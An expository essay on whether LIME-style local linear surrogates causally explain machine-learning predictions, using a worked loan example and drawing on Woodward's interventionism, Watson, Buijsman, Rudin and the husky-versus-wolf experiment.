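# Whether local linear surrogates of machine-learning models are causal explanations

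## Local linear surrogates and causal explanation

A local linear surrogate is a weighted sum that imitates a complex machine-learning model's outputs near one input. Practitioners fit these surrogates to black-box models, whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot readily follow, and offer the weights as the explanation of a single prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), made the practice common. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025).

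Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what distinguishes an explanation from a merely true description. In James Woodward's account of causal explanation, the best known, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different. Philosophers disagree about whether a surrogate's weights explain a prediction in this sense, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how LIME works and what Woodward's account requires.

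### How LIME builds a surrogate

Suppose a bank uses a black-box model to decide on loans. The model takes two features, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends only at 0.5 or above. One applicant earns 40 and owes 20. The model returns 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know why.

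LIME does not need access to the model's internals. It makes altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's output for each one. It gives each copy an importance that shrinks with its distance from the applicant's real data. Then it fits a weighted sum of the features to the recorded outputs, prioritizing a close match for the copies with the greatest importance, and reports the weights. The table shows a toy example with seven inputs, with the applicant's own data in the top row.

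| Income | Debt | Model's output | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The weighted sum that fits these rows best is

g = 0.408 + 0.0125 × (income − 40) − 0.015 × (debt − 20).

LIME would report a weight of +0.0125 for income and −0.015 for debt. These are the amounts by which the fitted sum changes, near this applicant, for each extra thousand of income or debt. Real runs use far more altered inputs, drawn at random, and change several features at once. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs to explain one prediction of a random forest, a model that in this case combined the outputs of a thousand decision trees. The explanation took under three seconds on a laptop.

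In general form, LIME picks the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of { L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) }.

Here x is the input whose prediction someone wants explained, f is the black-box model, and f(x) is its output. G is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, and g is one of them. πₓ is the closeness function, L is the surrogate's error near x, and Ω is the surrogate's complexity. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total in the braces smallest, and LIME returns that g as the explanation, ξ(x).

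For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues measure the error as

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over all the altered inputs. For each one LIME takes the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, squares it, and multiplies it by the closeness. The two symbols z and z′ stand for the same altered input in two forms. The first is the form the model takes, and the second is a form a person can read. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that encode words, for example, while z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words remain in the text. For images, z′ records which patches of similar pixels remain and which LIME has greyed out. In the loan example z and z′ are the same pair of numbers.

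The closeness function is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D(x, z) is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ is a width that the user sets. At distance zero the closeness is 1. The toy example uses straight-line distance and σ = 10, so a change of 10 thousand dollars has a closeness of 0.37 and a change of 20 thousand only 0.02. The effect is visible in the income weight. If all seven rows counted equally, it would be 0.0144 and not 0.0125, because the high output at an income of 60 would pull the line upwards. The altered inputs, together with the importance of each, make up the surrogate's neighbourhood, and its size matters: changing σ can drastically change the weights, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) show in *S-LIME*.

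The penalty Ω keeps the surrogate simple. For a decision tree it might be the depth of the tree, and for a weighted sum the number of non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit, where Ω is infinite for any sum with more than K non-zero weights and zero otherwise. Finding the exact optimum under this limit is intractable when there are many features, so LIME first selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives some weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those features by least squares. The loan surrogate has only two features, so it needs no such selection. With K = 1, however, the optimal surrogate would keep debt and drop income, since debt alone leaves the smaller error. Income would then have a weight of zero even though the model's output varies with it.

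A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's, and a fidelity figure means little unless the set of inputs is stated. A common measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than the best constant. The loan surrogate has an R² of 0.99 over the applicant's own data and the four nearest altered inputs. Its R² falls to 0.82 over all seven rows, mostly because it gives 0.66 at an income of 60, where the model gives 0.86. Ribeiro and colleagues regard fidelity near the input as essential and accept that a surrogate may fit badly elsewhere. They also name two cases in which even the local fit can fail: the model may be strongly nonlinear close to the input, or the readable features may be the wrong ones. For example, no list of present and absent patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

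For tabular data, the standard software adds a step that the toy example leaves out (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). It divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and generates altered inputs by choosing a random bin for each feature and then a value within it. The surrogate uses only whether each value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, so its weights apply to statements such as "income is between 35 and 48", not to each thousand dollars. Garreau and von Luxburg proved two results that support this default version. When the model is linear, the weights are proportional to the model's coefficients, and when the model does not use a feature, that feature's weight is zero, apart from sampling noise. Few black-box models are linear, so the first result is a minimum check on the method.

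### Scores, class labels and the decision boundary

The number 0.40 is the model's score. The bank uses it to assign a class label, "refuse" or "approve". The score can change by small amounts, but the label can only stay the same or flip. The inputs at which it flips form the decision boundary. With two features, such as income and debt, the boundary is a curve on a chart of one against the other, with refusals on one side and approvals on the other.

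LIME's core procedure fits a function that returns a real number. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that applying it to a classifier normally means fitting the probability of a given class, which here is the score. Setting the fitted sum g to 0.5 gives a straight line on the chart that approximates the model's curved boundary near the applicant. The line passes through an income of about 47.4 when debt is 20, and a debt of about 13.9 when income is 40. Along the line, each extra thousand of debt takes another 1.2 thousand of income to offset.

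Some black-box models return only a label. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) works with classifiers that output only 0 or 1, and Ribeiro and colleagues also allow f to be a yes-or-no indicator. Replacing the scores in the table with labels, 1 for every score of at least 0.5 and 0 for the rest, changes the fit. The same procedure then gives weights of about 0.046 for income and −0.050 for debt, and the line crosses the threshold at an income of 44.3. These weights summarize how approvals and refusals are distributed around the applicant. They do not have the same meaning as the earlier weights, because a label cannot rise by 0.046.

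A surrogate centred on the applicant may also give little information about a boundary that lies far away. For an applicant with a score of 0.05, every nearby altered copy might be refused, and a surrogate fitted to the labels would then have zero slope. A surrogate fitted to the scores would still have a slope, but locating the boundary would require extending the line well beyond the inputs used to fit it. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual centring harms the approximation of the local boundary for a similar reason, and propose sampling around a relevant part of the boundary instead.

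Explaining a model's numerical output is different from explaining the decision based on it. A change in debt may fully explain why the output is 0.40 rather than 0.54 without explaining why the application was refused rather than approved.

### Why deriving a fact does not explain it

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction modestly, as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. Philosophers of science have tried to define a more demanding kind of explanation. They call the thing to be explained, such as the length of a shadow, the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans.

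The modern debate about explanation started with Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out along with the standard objections. On this model, an explanation is a sound argument that needs at least one law of nature among its premises and whose conclusion states the fact to be explained. To explain why a sample of gas expanded, one cites the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure and the fact that this sample was heated at constant pressure. Hempel thought such an argument brings understanding because it shows that the outcome was to be expected.

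The example of a flagpole raises a problem for this idea. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. One can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the derivation seems to explain the length. But one can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. That argument also meets Hempel's conditions, yet nobody thinks that the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow.

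A second difficulty is that a derivation can rely on irrelevant premises. In Wesley Salmon's example, men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Salmon concluded, as many philosophers have since, that explaining an outcome requires citing its causes, and that a derivation can succeed without citing any.

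The loan surrogate has the same problem because it is an equation. Given a score and a debt, one can solve it for income. The result may be accurate, but the bank's score does not explain why the applicant earns $40,000.

Counterfactual dependence supplies the missing direction. One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. If the pole had been five metres tall, the shadow would have been five metres long, but if a lamp had lit up half of the shadow, the pole would have been just as tall. John Jones's not becoming pregnant does not depend on the pills, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

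Yet the phrase "if it had been different" does not specify how the difference comes about. Someone who sees a shorter shadow may reasonably infer a shorter pole, and might say that if the shadow had been five metres long, the pole would have been shorter. To rule out this counterfactual, one has to specify what kind of change to imagine.

### Interventions

Woodward uses interventions to distinguish causation from correlation. An intervention changes one variable in a way that affects the outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation disappears if someone sets the dial by hand without regard to the air pressure. But if an experimenter watches the air pressure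 and freely chooses to set the dial to match, low readings will still precede storms.

Woodward therefore places four conditions on an intervention, relative to a particular cause and effect. In a drug trial, the cause is whether a patient takes the drug, the effect is recovery, and the intervention is the experimenter's assignment of the drug.

1. The intervention alone fixes the value of the cause. Once the experimenter has assigned the drug, the patient's own wishes no longer influence who takes it.
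2. The intervention does not produce the effect by a route that bypasses the cause. A trial fails here if the ceremony of receiving treatment speeds recovery, as in the placebo effect.
3. The intervention does not itself result from something that influences the effect by another route. The experimenter who watches the air pressure breaks this condition, and so does a doctor who gives the drug only to patients who already look strong.
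4. The intervention leaves the effect's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through the cause to the effect. If the patients' diet improves on the day the drug arrives, a faster recovery may be due to the food.

The fourth condition in Woodward's 2003 book, as Buijsman (2022) quotes it in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, requires the intervention to be statistically independent of any other cause that reaches the effect by a separate route. Under this wording, a trial also fails if the treated patients merely happen to be younger. Randomized experiments are the textbook case of an intervention because a coin toss is unrelated to age, strength or diet.

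The four conditions do not mention people, so a natural event that meets them counts as an intervention. The theory can therefore treat the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move the moon. Woodward accepts that the conditions use causal notions and so cannot reduce causation to something simpler. Checking whether a drug assignment is an intervention requires knowing how the assignment came about and what else it affects, but not whether the drug works.

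The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines interventions differently, as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x. His definition doesn't cover whether anything could cause such a change. Woodward's conditions describe something that causes the change, so they raise the question of what it means for an intervention to be possible.

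Either definition gives a linear equation a causal meaning. Take Y = aX + U, where U gathers everything else that affects Y. Read causally, the equation implies that an intervention which raises X by one unit will raise Y by a. This is a stronger claim than a good fit to data, as a small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear. Suppose that schooling (X) raises income (Y), and that schooling and income both raise savings (Z):

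Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. This equation and the first form a new pair that has the same solutions as the original pair and implies the same correlations among schooling, income and savings. But intervening to raise someone's income would raise their savings only if the original pair is right. Observing more people's schooling, income and savings cannot show which pair is right, because the pairs differ only in what they imply about interventions.

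### Minimal explanation and invariance

With interventions in hand, Woodward can define explanation. Let the explanandum be that some variable Y has the value y. The explanans has two parts: a generalization G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. On page 203 of the 2003 book, Woodward counts the explanans as minimally explanatory if and only if it meets three conditions:

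1. The explanans and the explanandum are true, or approximately true.
2. According to G, Y takes the value y under an intervention that sets X to x.
3. At least one intervention would change X from x to some other value x′, and G correctly gives the value y′ that Y would then take, where y′ differs from y.

The explanation of the shadow's length by the flagpole's height meets the conditions. Its generalization is that the shadow's length equals the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle. With the sun at 45 degrees, this gives ten metres for a ten-metre pole, and it would correctly give five if someone sawed the pole in half. Explaining the pole's height by the shadow's length fails the third condition, because no intervention on the shadow changes the pole's height. The birth control explanation fails it too, because John Jones won't become pregnant whether or not he takes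 the pills.

An explanation in this sense answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. It requires a generalization, but Buijsman remarks that the bar is low, since the generalization may contain errors and need cover only one case in which the outcome changes. Buijsman shows why a generalization is needed with the example of a baseball breaking a window. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" can be a true answer to why the glass broke, because a sufficiently heavy Earth would have pulled the ball to the ground first. It explains very little, however, without the laws that connect mass, gravity and the path of the ball. Telling a loan applicant that a higher income would have led to approval seems much more helpful, but Buijsman thinks this is because we silently supply a rule linking income to the amount a person can borrow,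 and we may supply the wrong one.

To put the loan surrogate into this form, let Y be the model's score, with the value 0.40, and let X be the pair of income and debt, with the values 40 and 20. The generalization G is the fitted sum. It is disputed whether the sum is true enough, whether altering the numbers in an application counts as an intervention, and whether the score is the right explanandum.

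The third condition requires one correct answer about a changed case, but most useful generalizations give many. Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it relates changes in one variable to changes in another and would continue to hold under interventions. Invariance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) contrasts Hooke's law with Newton's law of gravitation. Hooke's law, F = −kX, relates the force with which a spring pulls back to how far it is stretched. It holds for moderate stretches but fails when the spring breaks. Newton's law holds over an enormous range of masses and distances, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Both are causal generalizations and can explain, whereas a generalization that held under no intervention could not.

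An explanation with a wider range of invariance is generally deeper, because we can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the ground from the time it has been falling. With Newton's law, we can also work out how the speed would change if the Earth were heavier, or if the body started its fall from far above the surface. On the interventionist view, an explanation does not become deeper merely by covering more kinds of thing. The combination of Galileo's law and Boyle's law about the pressure of gases applies to more systems than either law alone, but we learn nothing new from it about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

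### Three questions in one

The question "Why did the model give this applicant 0.40?" can be about how the output depends on the input. Someone who asks it in this sense wants to know what the score would have been with an income of 50, or with no debt, and which features make no difference. In principle, one could answer by varying the inputs and observing the outputs, without examining the model's internals.

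It can also be a question about how the model computes its output. For a random forest, the answer would describe the path that the numbers 40 and 20 take through each tree and how the forest combines the results. Philosophers who think that explaining an outcome means describing its mechanism, the organized parts that together produce it, treat this question as separate from questions about dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Likewise, two lending models could return the same score for every possible applicant but calculate it quite differently. All questions about how the score depends on income and debt would then have the same answers for both models, but questions about the computation would not.

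The applicant may instead want to know why people with this income and debt so often fail to repay. The answer depends on the data-generating process, the causal processes in the world that produced the bank's training data. Debt may strain households' budgets until they miss payments, or insecure work may lead people both to borrow and to default, with the debt itself doing little harm. As debt rises, the model's score could fall in exactly the same way in both cases.

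Ribeiro and colleagues found a gap between model and world when they applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out test messages. For one message, LIME's explanation picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so the word was statistically useful to the classifier even though it has no connection with what anyone believes.

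Even the direction of an explanation can differ between a model and what it models. Buijsman imagines an algorithm that calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The shadow's length partly explains why the algorithm returned ten metres, because it was one of the inputs. The pole itself is ten metres tall for other reasons, such as the length its makers cut it to.

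## The view that surrogates causally explain the model

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that anyone who asks why a model made a prediction is asking for a causal explanation. In Watson's example, a highly accurate model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the treatment is aggressive and potentially dangerous. When he and his doctor ask why the model made this diagnosis, the company that licenses the software tells them to accept it because of the model's accuracy.

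That reply may be a reason to believe the diagnosis, but it does not explain the diagnosis. Jack and Dr. Jill want to know why the model returned this disease rather than some other result for Jack's data. Watson thinks that all methods for interpreting machine-learning models try, more or less explicitly, to answer questions of this form, and that a successful answer must meet Woodward's three conditions. An answer is unfaithful to the model if its generalization is not even approximately true. It fails to give a sufficient condition for the output if it does not yield the actual output from the actual input, and it fails to give a necessary condition if it identifies no change that would have altered the output.

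Dr. Jill could look for a patient who is medically similar to Jack but received a different diagnosis. She could also rerun the model on Jack's data with only his heart rate lowered. If the model no longer returns the disease, Watson says, she may conclude that Jack's heart rate is causally responsible for the original diagnosis. Watson reads the weights of local linear surrogates in the same way, saying that heart rate may receive the largest weight because it has the greatest causal effect on the model's output.

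### Why models are easy subjects for causal inference

Finding causes is usually hard. A regularity that has held so far may not hold tomorrow. Two variables may be correlated only because a third, called a confounder, influences both, as air pressure influences barometer readings and storms. And nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug, so a randomized trial measures the average effect over many patients, not the effect on any one of them.

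Watson argues that these obstacles disappear when the task is to trace how a model's inputs affect its outputs, as long as the model is static, deterministic and accessible. A static model does not retrain while someone is studying it, a deterministic one does not use random sampling in its predictions, and an accessible one costs little or nothing to query.

Suppose that the bank's lending model has all three properties. If we enter the applicant's data again tomorrow, the model will still return 0.40. If we raise the income from 40 to 50 and leave the debt at 20, it returns 0.54. Only the income can account for the difference, because the model takes just two inputs and the debt has not changed. The model has no access to age or education, so it does not matter that people with higher incomes may also be older or better educated. The two queries also give the effect for this particular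 applicant, an increase of 0.14, whereas no trial could measure a drug's effect on a single patient so directly.

Part of the problem of induction remains. A query reveals the model's output at one input, but a surrogate generalizes from the inputs LIME has tried to others nearby, and even a deterministic model's output can jump sharply between two nearby inputs. Watson criticizes LIME and similar methods for not estimating how often their explanations are wrong.

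Watson's argument also concerns causes of the model's output, which may not cause anything else. Even if a lower heart rate would change the diagnosis, slowing Jack's heart might do nothing for his disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, likewise argue that a faithful account of a model does not by itself support claims about the world. But sometimes people want to know about the model itself. If Jack suspected that the model had misdiagnosed him because of his race, he would need to know how its output depends on race, whatever the biology of the disease. Watson considers LIME appropriate for this purpose.

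### Generalizations and lone counterfactuals

Dr. Jill's query about heart rate gives her a single counterfactual. Buijsman, who has since turned to the mathematical nature of these models in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argued in 2022 that a single counterfactual is not enough. In Buijsman's initial definition, an explanation of the output that a black-box model b returns for an input X₁ is a generalization G such that

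G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε,

and such that, for at least one other input X₂,

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, where b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁).

Here ε is a margin of error chosen in advance. The generalization must match the model to within ε at the actual input and at some input where the model's output is different.

The loan surrogate meets this definition with a margin of 0.02. For the applicant's data, the fitted sum gives 0.408 and the model gives 0.40. With an income of 50, the sum gives 0.533 and the model gives 0.54. The sum also puts both cases on the correct side of the bank's 0.5 threshold, so it can help explain why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it.

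The margin has to be small compared with the difference between the outputs. With a margin of 0.1, a generalization that returned 0.47 for every applicant would pass, because 0.47 is within 0.1 of both 0.40 and 0.54. But it would imply that income makes no difference. Woodward's wording rules this out, since the generalization must give both the old output and the new one.

Buijsman requires a generalization because, as the example of the baseball and the window showed, a counterfactual helps people only when they can infer a generalization from it. Sometimes they can't, even when the counterfactual involves only a small change. In one of Buijsman's examples, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone who learns only this knows that the colour of the shovel mattered,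 but can't tell whether the classifier would make the same mistake with a yellow car, or with a smaller shovel.

Buijsman also appeals to experiments with users. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations of a system that gives advice on insulin doses. According to Buijsman, people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the factor behind the decision or at predicting what the system would do. People who saw a rule were significantly better at identifying the factor, but no better at predicting the system. The researchers suspected that the rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision. The experiment also separates rules from counterfactuals less sharply than Buijsman's argument requires, because the rules were themselves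 counterfactuals with a threshold. One rule was that, with an alcohol intake of one unit or less, the system would have advised a normal dose.

Older evidence comes from a controlled study with over 200 participants, which Lim, Dey and Avrahami report in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (2009). Buijsman cites it as evidence that people predict a system's behaviour most accurately when they see the rules behind its output, or the rules that explain why it did not give some other output. However, the study found that explaining why the system behaved as it did improved understanding and trust, while explaining why it did not behave differently led to lower understanding but adequate performance. This is awkward for Buijsman's view that a full explanation must show why the model gave one output rather than another.

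None of these experiments tested LIME. The closest experiment Buijsman cites is by Chromik and colleagues (2021), who showed people a collection of local explanations built from Shapley values, another way of attributing a prediction to its features. People generalized from these explanations, but usually incorrectly. The studies support the claim that people learn little from isolated cases, but they do not show that people learn more from local weights.

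Buijsman denies that LIME, as people normally use it, gives full explanations. A list of important features shows which variables matter but not how the output would change, and LIME does not let users choose which alternative output to ask about. This is mainly a problem with what LIME reports. The fitted sum, including its constant term, is the kind of generalization Buijsman asks for, and an applicant who has it can work out the answer for any nearby alternative, including the income they would have needed for approval.

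A linear surrogate does better than a rule-based method in one respect, because its weighted sum covers the whole range of a feature with one generalization. Buijsman discusses the rule-based method LORE, which might give one rule on which the model refuses a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and another on which it grants the loan if the income is above 900. Neither rule covers an income of 850. A linear surrogate does cover it, although what it implies about that income may be false.

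### How deep a local rule can be

Anything that meets the definition is an explanation, but not necessarily a good one. Buijsman draws on work about explanatory depth in the philosophy of science and judges explanations by how abstract their variables are, how many cases they cover and how accurate they are.

Abstract variables are better because they apply correctly to more counterfactual cases. In one of Woodward's examples, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet object. "Because the object was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. But a variable can be too abstract. "Because something stimulated the pigeon" would be a worse explanation, where the stimulus could be a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain. Buijsman therefore favours the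 most abstract variables that do not bring in factors irrelevant to the case.

A surrogate's variables are readable features that someone chose before fitting it. For an image, LIME's patches are more abstract than single pixels, but each is still part of one particular image. If the classifier labels an image a banana because most of it is yellow, the best explanation would refer to the dominant colour. LIME cannot find that explanation by switching patches on and off, so the user has to look at the highlighted patches and notice what they have in common.

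Surrogates do worst on the number of cases they cover. Buijsman counts both the inputs and the models to which a generalization applies. One image classifier recognized a fish called the tench partly by the fingers in the picture, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. A broad explanation would be that an irrelevant feature was strongly correlated with the correct label in the training data, so relying on it was the easiest way to improve accuracy. The same explanation can apply to a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs. The loan surrogate, by contrast, applies to one model, and only to applicants whose income and debt are close to one person's.

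Buijsman suggests measuring accuracy by the average squared difference between the generalization and the model, over all the inputs and models under consideration. The loan surrogate is very accurate over a narrow range, as its R² figures showed, but less accurate when the same sum is applied to more cases. Buijsman does not think that the more accurate generalization is always the better explanation, and suggests that a small decision tree might explain more than a larger, somewhat more accurate one.

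By these criteria, a rule that holds only near one input can be an explanation, but a shallow one. It is like a version of Hooke's law that works for one spring over a small range of stretches. The loan applicant can learn from the surrogate what a slightly higher income would have done, but not how the bank treats people who earn twice as much or why debt counts against anyone.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

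A difference-maker is a factor whose change would change the outcome. To test whether surrogates can help people find one, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

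The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then answered the same questions after seeing the photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction. Three independent evaluators judged by majority whether each answer mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

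Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using. Afterwards, 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

This is good evidence that a surrogate can point people to a real difference-maker, because the researchers knew the right answer independently of LIME. LIME's method also suits a causal question, because it greys out some patches while leaving the others unchanged, and so measures the effect of changing the patches themselves. Comparing ordinary photographs could mislead, since snow may occur together with other things that influence a classifier, such as the light.

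However, all the students in the experiment saw the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same ten photographs a second time. The experiment also tested whether people could identify the relevant feature, not whether the surrogate's weights were correct. LIME only marked patches, and the students identified them as snow. Because the classifier also reacted to light backgrounds, "brightness near the bottom of the picture" may describe what made the difference more accurately than "snow" does.

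### Two objections

An obvious objection is that the surrogate did not cause the prediction. The bank's model returned 0.40 before LIME fitted the surrogate, and it would have returned 0.40 without it.

This is true, but Woodward's account does not require a generalization to be a cause. In Buijsman's version, the causes are the model's inputs, here the income of 40 and the debt of 20, and the generalization describes how the output depends on them. Hooke's law and the formula for the length of a shadow are not causes either, yet both can be part of a causal explanation. If the objection worked against surrogates, it would work against these too.

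The objection does show how much depends on the surrogate's accuracy. Schuster and Boge (2025) warn in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that explanations derived only from a model's outputs may reflect artifacts of the explanation method. They say of SHAP, a relative of LIME based on Shapley values, that altering inputs does not generally establish causal relations for the user, though it can sometimes identify potential causes to be confirmed later. When the claim is only about the model, confirmation can be easy. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can paste a husky onto a snowy background and run the classifier again.

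Another objection is that the surrogate adds nothing to the queries it summarizes. LIME may query the model thousands of times to produce a handful of weights. The weighted sum only approximates the recorded outputs, so summarizing them may seem only to lose information.

Buijsman would reply that a list of cases does not explain what makes them alike. If a child asks why a bird is a robin, a long list of robin sightings is a poor answer, and "because it has a distinctive red breast" is a good one. A complete table of a model's inputs and outputs would be a poor explanation too. It would be accurate for every input, but its variables would often be as fine-grained as single pixels, it would apply to no other model, and nobody could take it in.

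The surrogate also predicts outputs for inputs that were not queried. The table of seven inputs contains no applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20, but the fitted sum implies a score of about 0.47 for one, which the bank could check by running the model. A summary that only repeated the recorded outputs would make no prediction about a new applicant.

Fitting a linear surrogate to a model's outputs on many altered inputs can reveal features that simpler tests of the model miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regression models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. Because these classifiers were interpretable and used at most ten features for any review, the researchers knew which features mattered. LIME found over 90% of them on average, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A procedure that removed one word at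 a time did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a review contains "superb" or "gripping" and 0 otherwise, and a particular review contains both. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, so testing the words one at a time would suggest that neither matters. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of the words' presence and absence, counting each combination equally, gives each word a weight of 0.5. This correctly identifies both words as relevant, but anyone who reads the weight as the effect of deleting "superb" from this review will wrongly expect the output to fall by 0.5.

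## The objection that surrogates only rationalize, and the reply from idealization

To rationalize a decision is to give a plausible reason that did not produce it. Several critics think surrogates do this for models. They object that the surrogate played no part in the prediction and also misdescribes whatever did.

### Why critics think the explanations are wrong

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong cannot rely on the explanation for any case. Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start. One such model, which consists of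 three rules about age and past crimes, predicts whether people will be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in parole and bail decisions.

Rudin's argument applies to explanations of a whole model. A readable surrogate of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, but it can still match the model perfectly in a small neighbourhood around the applicant. Suppose the bank's model were exactly linear for incomes between 30 and 50 and curved everywhere else. The right weighted sum would be correct throughout that range, even though it could not replace the whole model.

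Rudin also argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using quite different features, and this is harder to answer. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses only age and criminal history could therefore look as if it used race, especially if it is nonlinear, as COMPAS seems to be. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

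LIME is less prone to this mistake than ProPublica's method. ProPublica used the records of real defendants, whose race, age and criminal history are correlated. For tabular data, LIME samples each feature separately, which breaks up such correlations. It also normally varies only the model's inputs, so it could not give race a weight if the model doesn't receive it. The protection is weaker when the readable features differ from the model's real inputs, as they do for images.

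In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) explicitly accuse methods like LIME of rationalizing. They say these methods produce rationales for a model's predictions that are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions or related causally to them". Doctors who read these rationales may wrongly believe they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels of a scan can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why.

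They make an exception for researchers who use approximations to generate hypotheses they can test. They also recommend letting people ask a medical model for its outputs on altered inputs. LIME automates this kind of query, so they must object to how the answers are used afterward, when LIME condenses them into a few weights and someone presents those weights as the reason for the model's output.

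*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors, turns the objection into a dilemma. If a surrogate matches the black-box model completely and faithfully, the model was interpretable all along and the surrogate is superfluous. If it does not, the relation between the two is itself opaque, so we need a third model to explain it, a fourth to explain the third, and so on without end. The paper compares this result to Russell's paradox in set theory.

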